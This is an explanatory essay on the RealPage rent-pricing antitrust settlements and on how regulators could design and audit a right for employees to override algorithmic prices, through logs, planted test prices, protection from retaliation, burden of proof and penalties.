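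The government also sued six landlords that used the software, and several have settled. Courthouse News reported that Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 apartments, settled in August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026) forbids Greystar to use software from any vendor that requires or pays it to accept recommendations. The software may have a price floor only if Greystar or the building's owner chose it. If Greystar uses a vendor other than RealPage, that vendor must certify that its product meets these terms.

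This extends the protection beyond RealPage, because a competing vendor that wants Greystar's business must also leave its clients free to reject recommendations, even though the government never sued it. However, the protection depends on vendors certifying their compliance accurately.

Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments, agreed to similar terms in July 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), it will get a monitor only if it uses outside software without the required certificate or if the court finds that it broke the terms. Its compliance officer must audit the company every year, including a random selection of the employees who run its buildings. Such audits would be useful in any override rule, because the staff who face the recommendations each morning know best whether they feel free to reject them. The Justice Department's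 *Competitive Impact Statement* explains a later settlement with another landlord, Pinnacle.

LivCor settled with the federal government in December 2025 and separately agreed to pay nine states $7 million. A judge approved the state deal in June, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). LivCor denies wrongdoing in the Colorado Attorney General's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal With Prejudice* (2026), under which the payment "is not a penalty". The states may spend the money on antitrust enforcement or other public purposes. The agreement sets none of it aside for renters, who can still bring their own claims.

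### What the judgment protects

Together, these settlements protect a landlord's freedom to charge something other than the recommended rent. If the software recommends $2,100 for an apartment that rented for $2,000, RealPage may not hinder a manager who enters $2,000 or $2,200 instead, because the judgment protects overrides in both directions.

The judgment includes no duty to charge less, so a landlord can accept every recommendation, or set generous auto-accept limits and never look again, without violating it.

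The judgment also leaves employees exposed to punishment by their own employers. RealPage may not punish a landlord for overriding its recommended rent, but the landlord may still reprimand a manager who charges less. The ban on retaliation covers people who talk to the monitor but does not mention anyone who changes a rent.

Only the government and RealPage can ask the court to enforce the terms. A landlord can report pressure from RealPage to the monitor, but a tenant who suspects that the software inflated her rent has no formal role. She can sue separately under antitrust law for three times her loss, but she would have to prove RealPage's wrongdoing without help from the judgment. If she overpaid by $60 a month for a year, winning would get her $2,160 and her legal fees.

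### A named holder and a working control

A law that gave people inside a company a right to override would need some provisions from the RealPage judgment and some new ones. It would first have to say who holds the right. The judgment protects every user of the software, which makes sense when the threat comes from the vendor. But if everyone inside a company holds the right, each employee can leave it to others to use, so a specific person should be responsible for each price.

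A seller could comply on paper by naming an executive who never opens the pricing system, or by making one manager responsible for 40,000 products. Log-in records would show that the executive never uses the system, and dividing the manager's working hours by the number of prices would show that the workload is impossible. An inspector could also pick a price from 10 p.m. the previous Saturday, ask the seller who could have changed it then, and phone that person.

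The holder of the right also needs a control that changes what buyers pay. Even a working override button may achieve little if the software restores its own price at the next update or, as RealPage's software allegedly did, adjusts the new price afterwards. Someone who inspected only the button would not find either problem.

A better test is to override a price and then shop for the product. If a manager changes $4.92 to $4.00, an inspector should see $4.00 in the app, and again the next morning unless the manager set an earlier end date. The inspector should also time how long it takes to accept a price and to override one. If accepting takes two seconds and overriding takes three minutes, the company is discouraging overrides, even if its policy allows them.

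### Logs

Someone reviewing a price a year later can judge what happened only from records. A useful log contains the software's price, the price buyers paid, who made the decision and when, how long the new price lasted, and how many units sold at each price. Recording only whether the software's price was accepted is not enough, as RealPage's measure of acceptance showed.

The easiest way to fake compliance is to record that an employee approved each price. An inspector can detect this from the timestamps. If a log shows 500 approvals in the same minute, the reviewer spent an average of 0.12 seconds on each. Thousands of identical reasons for approval also suggest that the software generated them or that an employee picked them from a drop-down menu. A seller might also alter the log before an inspection, so the inspector should compare a sample of entries with customers' receipts, which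 the seller cannot edit.

A log can also show whether managers raised or lowered prices. If they changed 1,000 prices and raised 900 of them, the company was using the right mainly to charge more. This would not necessarily break a law that allows overrides in both directions, but legislators who meant to protect buyers would want to know about it.

### Protection from retaliation

A pricing manager who cuts profitable prices costs the employer who sets her salary money. Almost any company could forbid punishing overrides but still discourage them by paying bonuses on profit margins, because she would lose money each time she used the right. RealPage's advisory clients allegedly agreed to something similar when they changed their leasing agents' commissions.

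An inspector could compare the pay, promotions and departures of staff who often lowered prices with those of colleagues who rarely did. One resignation in a team of five could be chance, so the comparison works only in large companies or over several years. In smaller companies, the law could presume that a dismissal soon after a run of price cuts is retaliation, unless the employer proves another reason. But this would make it harder for employers to stop managers who carelessly give away stock, as some do, and employers should be able to stop them. An annual limit on the revenue each manager can give up through overrides would protect both sides better than leaving every dispute to a court.

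### Planted prices

Planting bad prices in the review queue is the most direct test of whether reviewers are paying attention, but the system must cancel any they approve before buyers see them.

Using more planted prices makes it easier to tell careful reviewers from careless ones. Suppose a careful reviewer stops 80 percent of them and a careless one stops 30 percent. With five planted prices and a pass mark of three, 94 percent of careful reviewers and 16 percent of careless ones pass. With 20 planted prices and a pass mark of 12, 99 percent of careful reviewers and 0.5 percent of careless ones pass. For a reviewer who sees 160 alarms a day, 20 extra prices spread over a month would hardly add to the work.

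A seller running its own test could plant only absurd prices, such as a $24 million book, or warn staff beforehand. The regulator or monitor should therefore choose the dates and the planted prices, which should resemble the harmful prices buyers actually face. If ordinary overcharges are around 8 percent, a reviewer who catches only tenfold errors has not shown that she can protect buyers from them.

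Passing the test proves only that reviewers can recognise a bad price. A manager whose bonus depends on margins may stop every price she suspects is a test and approve real prices that are just as bad. An inspector can detect this by comparing how often reviewers stop planted prices with how often they stop real ones that set off the same trigger.

### Burden of proof

Sellers hold nearly all the evidence about their prices, so the outcome of many cases will depend on who has to prove what. If the evidence suggests a 60 percent chance that a vendor obstructed overrides, the government would win under the standard in the RealPage judgment. It would almost certainly lose under the usual contempt standard, which requires clear and convincing evidence, a probability much higher than 60 percent.

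The judgment reduces how much the government has to prove but leaves the burden of proof on the government. For an override duty, the law could go further and assume that nobody reviewed a flagged price unless the seller's log shows a review. Electricity rules already put some of the burden on power plant owners in a similar way.

If the burden shifts and sellers must give a reason for every flagged price, they can meet the requirement with invented reasons, since a language model can write 500 plausible ones in a few minutes. An inspector could choose 20 at random and ask the employee named in each to explain it without the file. If none of the employees can remember the reasons, the log is evidence against the seller.

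### Penalties and refunds

RealPage's federal judgment includes no fine for past conduct and no refund for renters. RealPage must pay for a monitor and could be held in contempt for future violations. Greystar's separate $7 million settlement with nine states comes to about $8.50 for each apartment it manages nationally, while one estimate put renters' loss at $25 a month per apartment. The comparison is rough, because the settlement covers only nine states and not every apartment used the software, but it suggests that a settlement of this size would deter few landlords by itself.

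The penalty needed to deter a seller depends on the chance of detection. If a harmful price earns a seller $100,000 and inspectors catch one such price in ten, a seller who only has to return the money expects to lose $10,000 and keep $90,000. Refunds and fines together would have to reach $1 million to remove the expected profit. Spending more on planted prices and surprise checks could allow a smaller penalty. If inspectors caught one harmful price in two, $200,000 would be enough.

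A seller could keep a penalty small by counting a million overcharged purchases as one violation, so the law should specify whether to count violations by price, by day or by customer. A company can also blame a junior employee for the problem. The log would show whether she had the time and permission to correct the price, or whether executives had given her a job that nobody could do.

Refunds give buyers who paid before anyone intervened the difference between what they paid and the fallback price. Few people will fill in a form to recover 92 cents on a box of crackers, so a seller that offers refunds only on request will keep most of the money. Vouchers that expire after 30 days have much the same effect. The simplest check is to add up the overcharges in the sales records and compare the total with what buyers received. If the seller overcharged 10,000 shoppers by 92 cents and paid back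 $300, it still owes $8,900.
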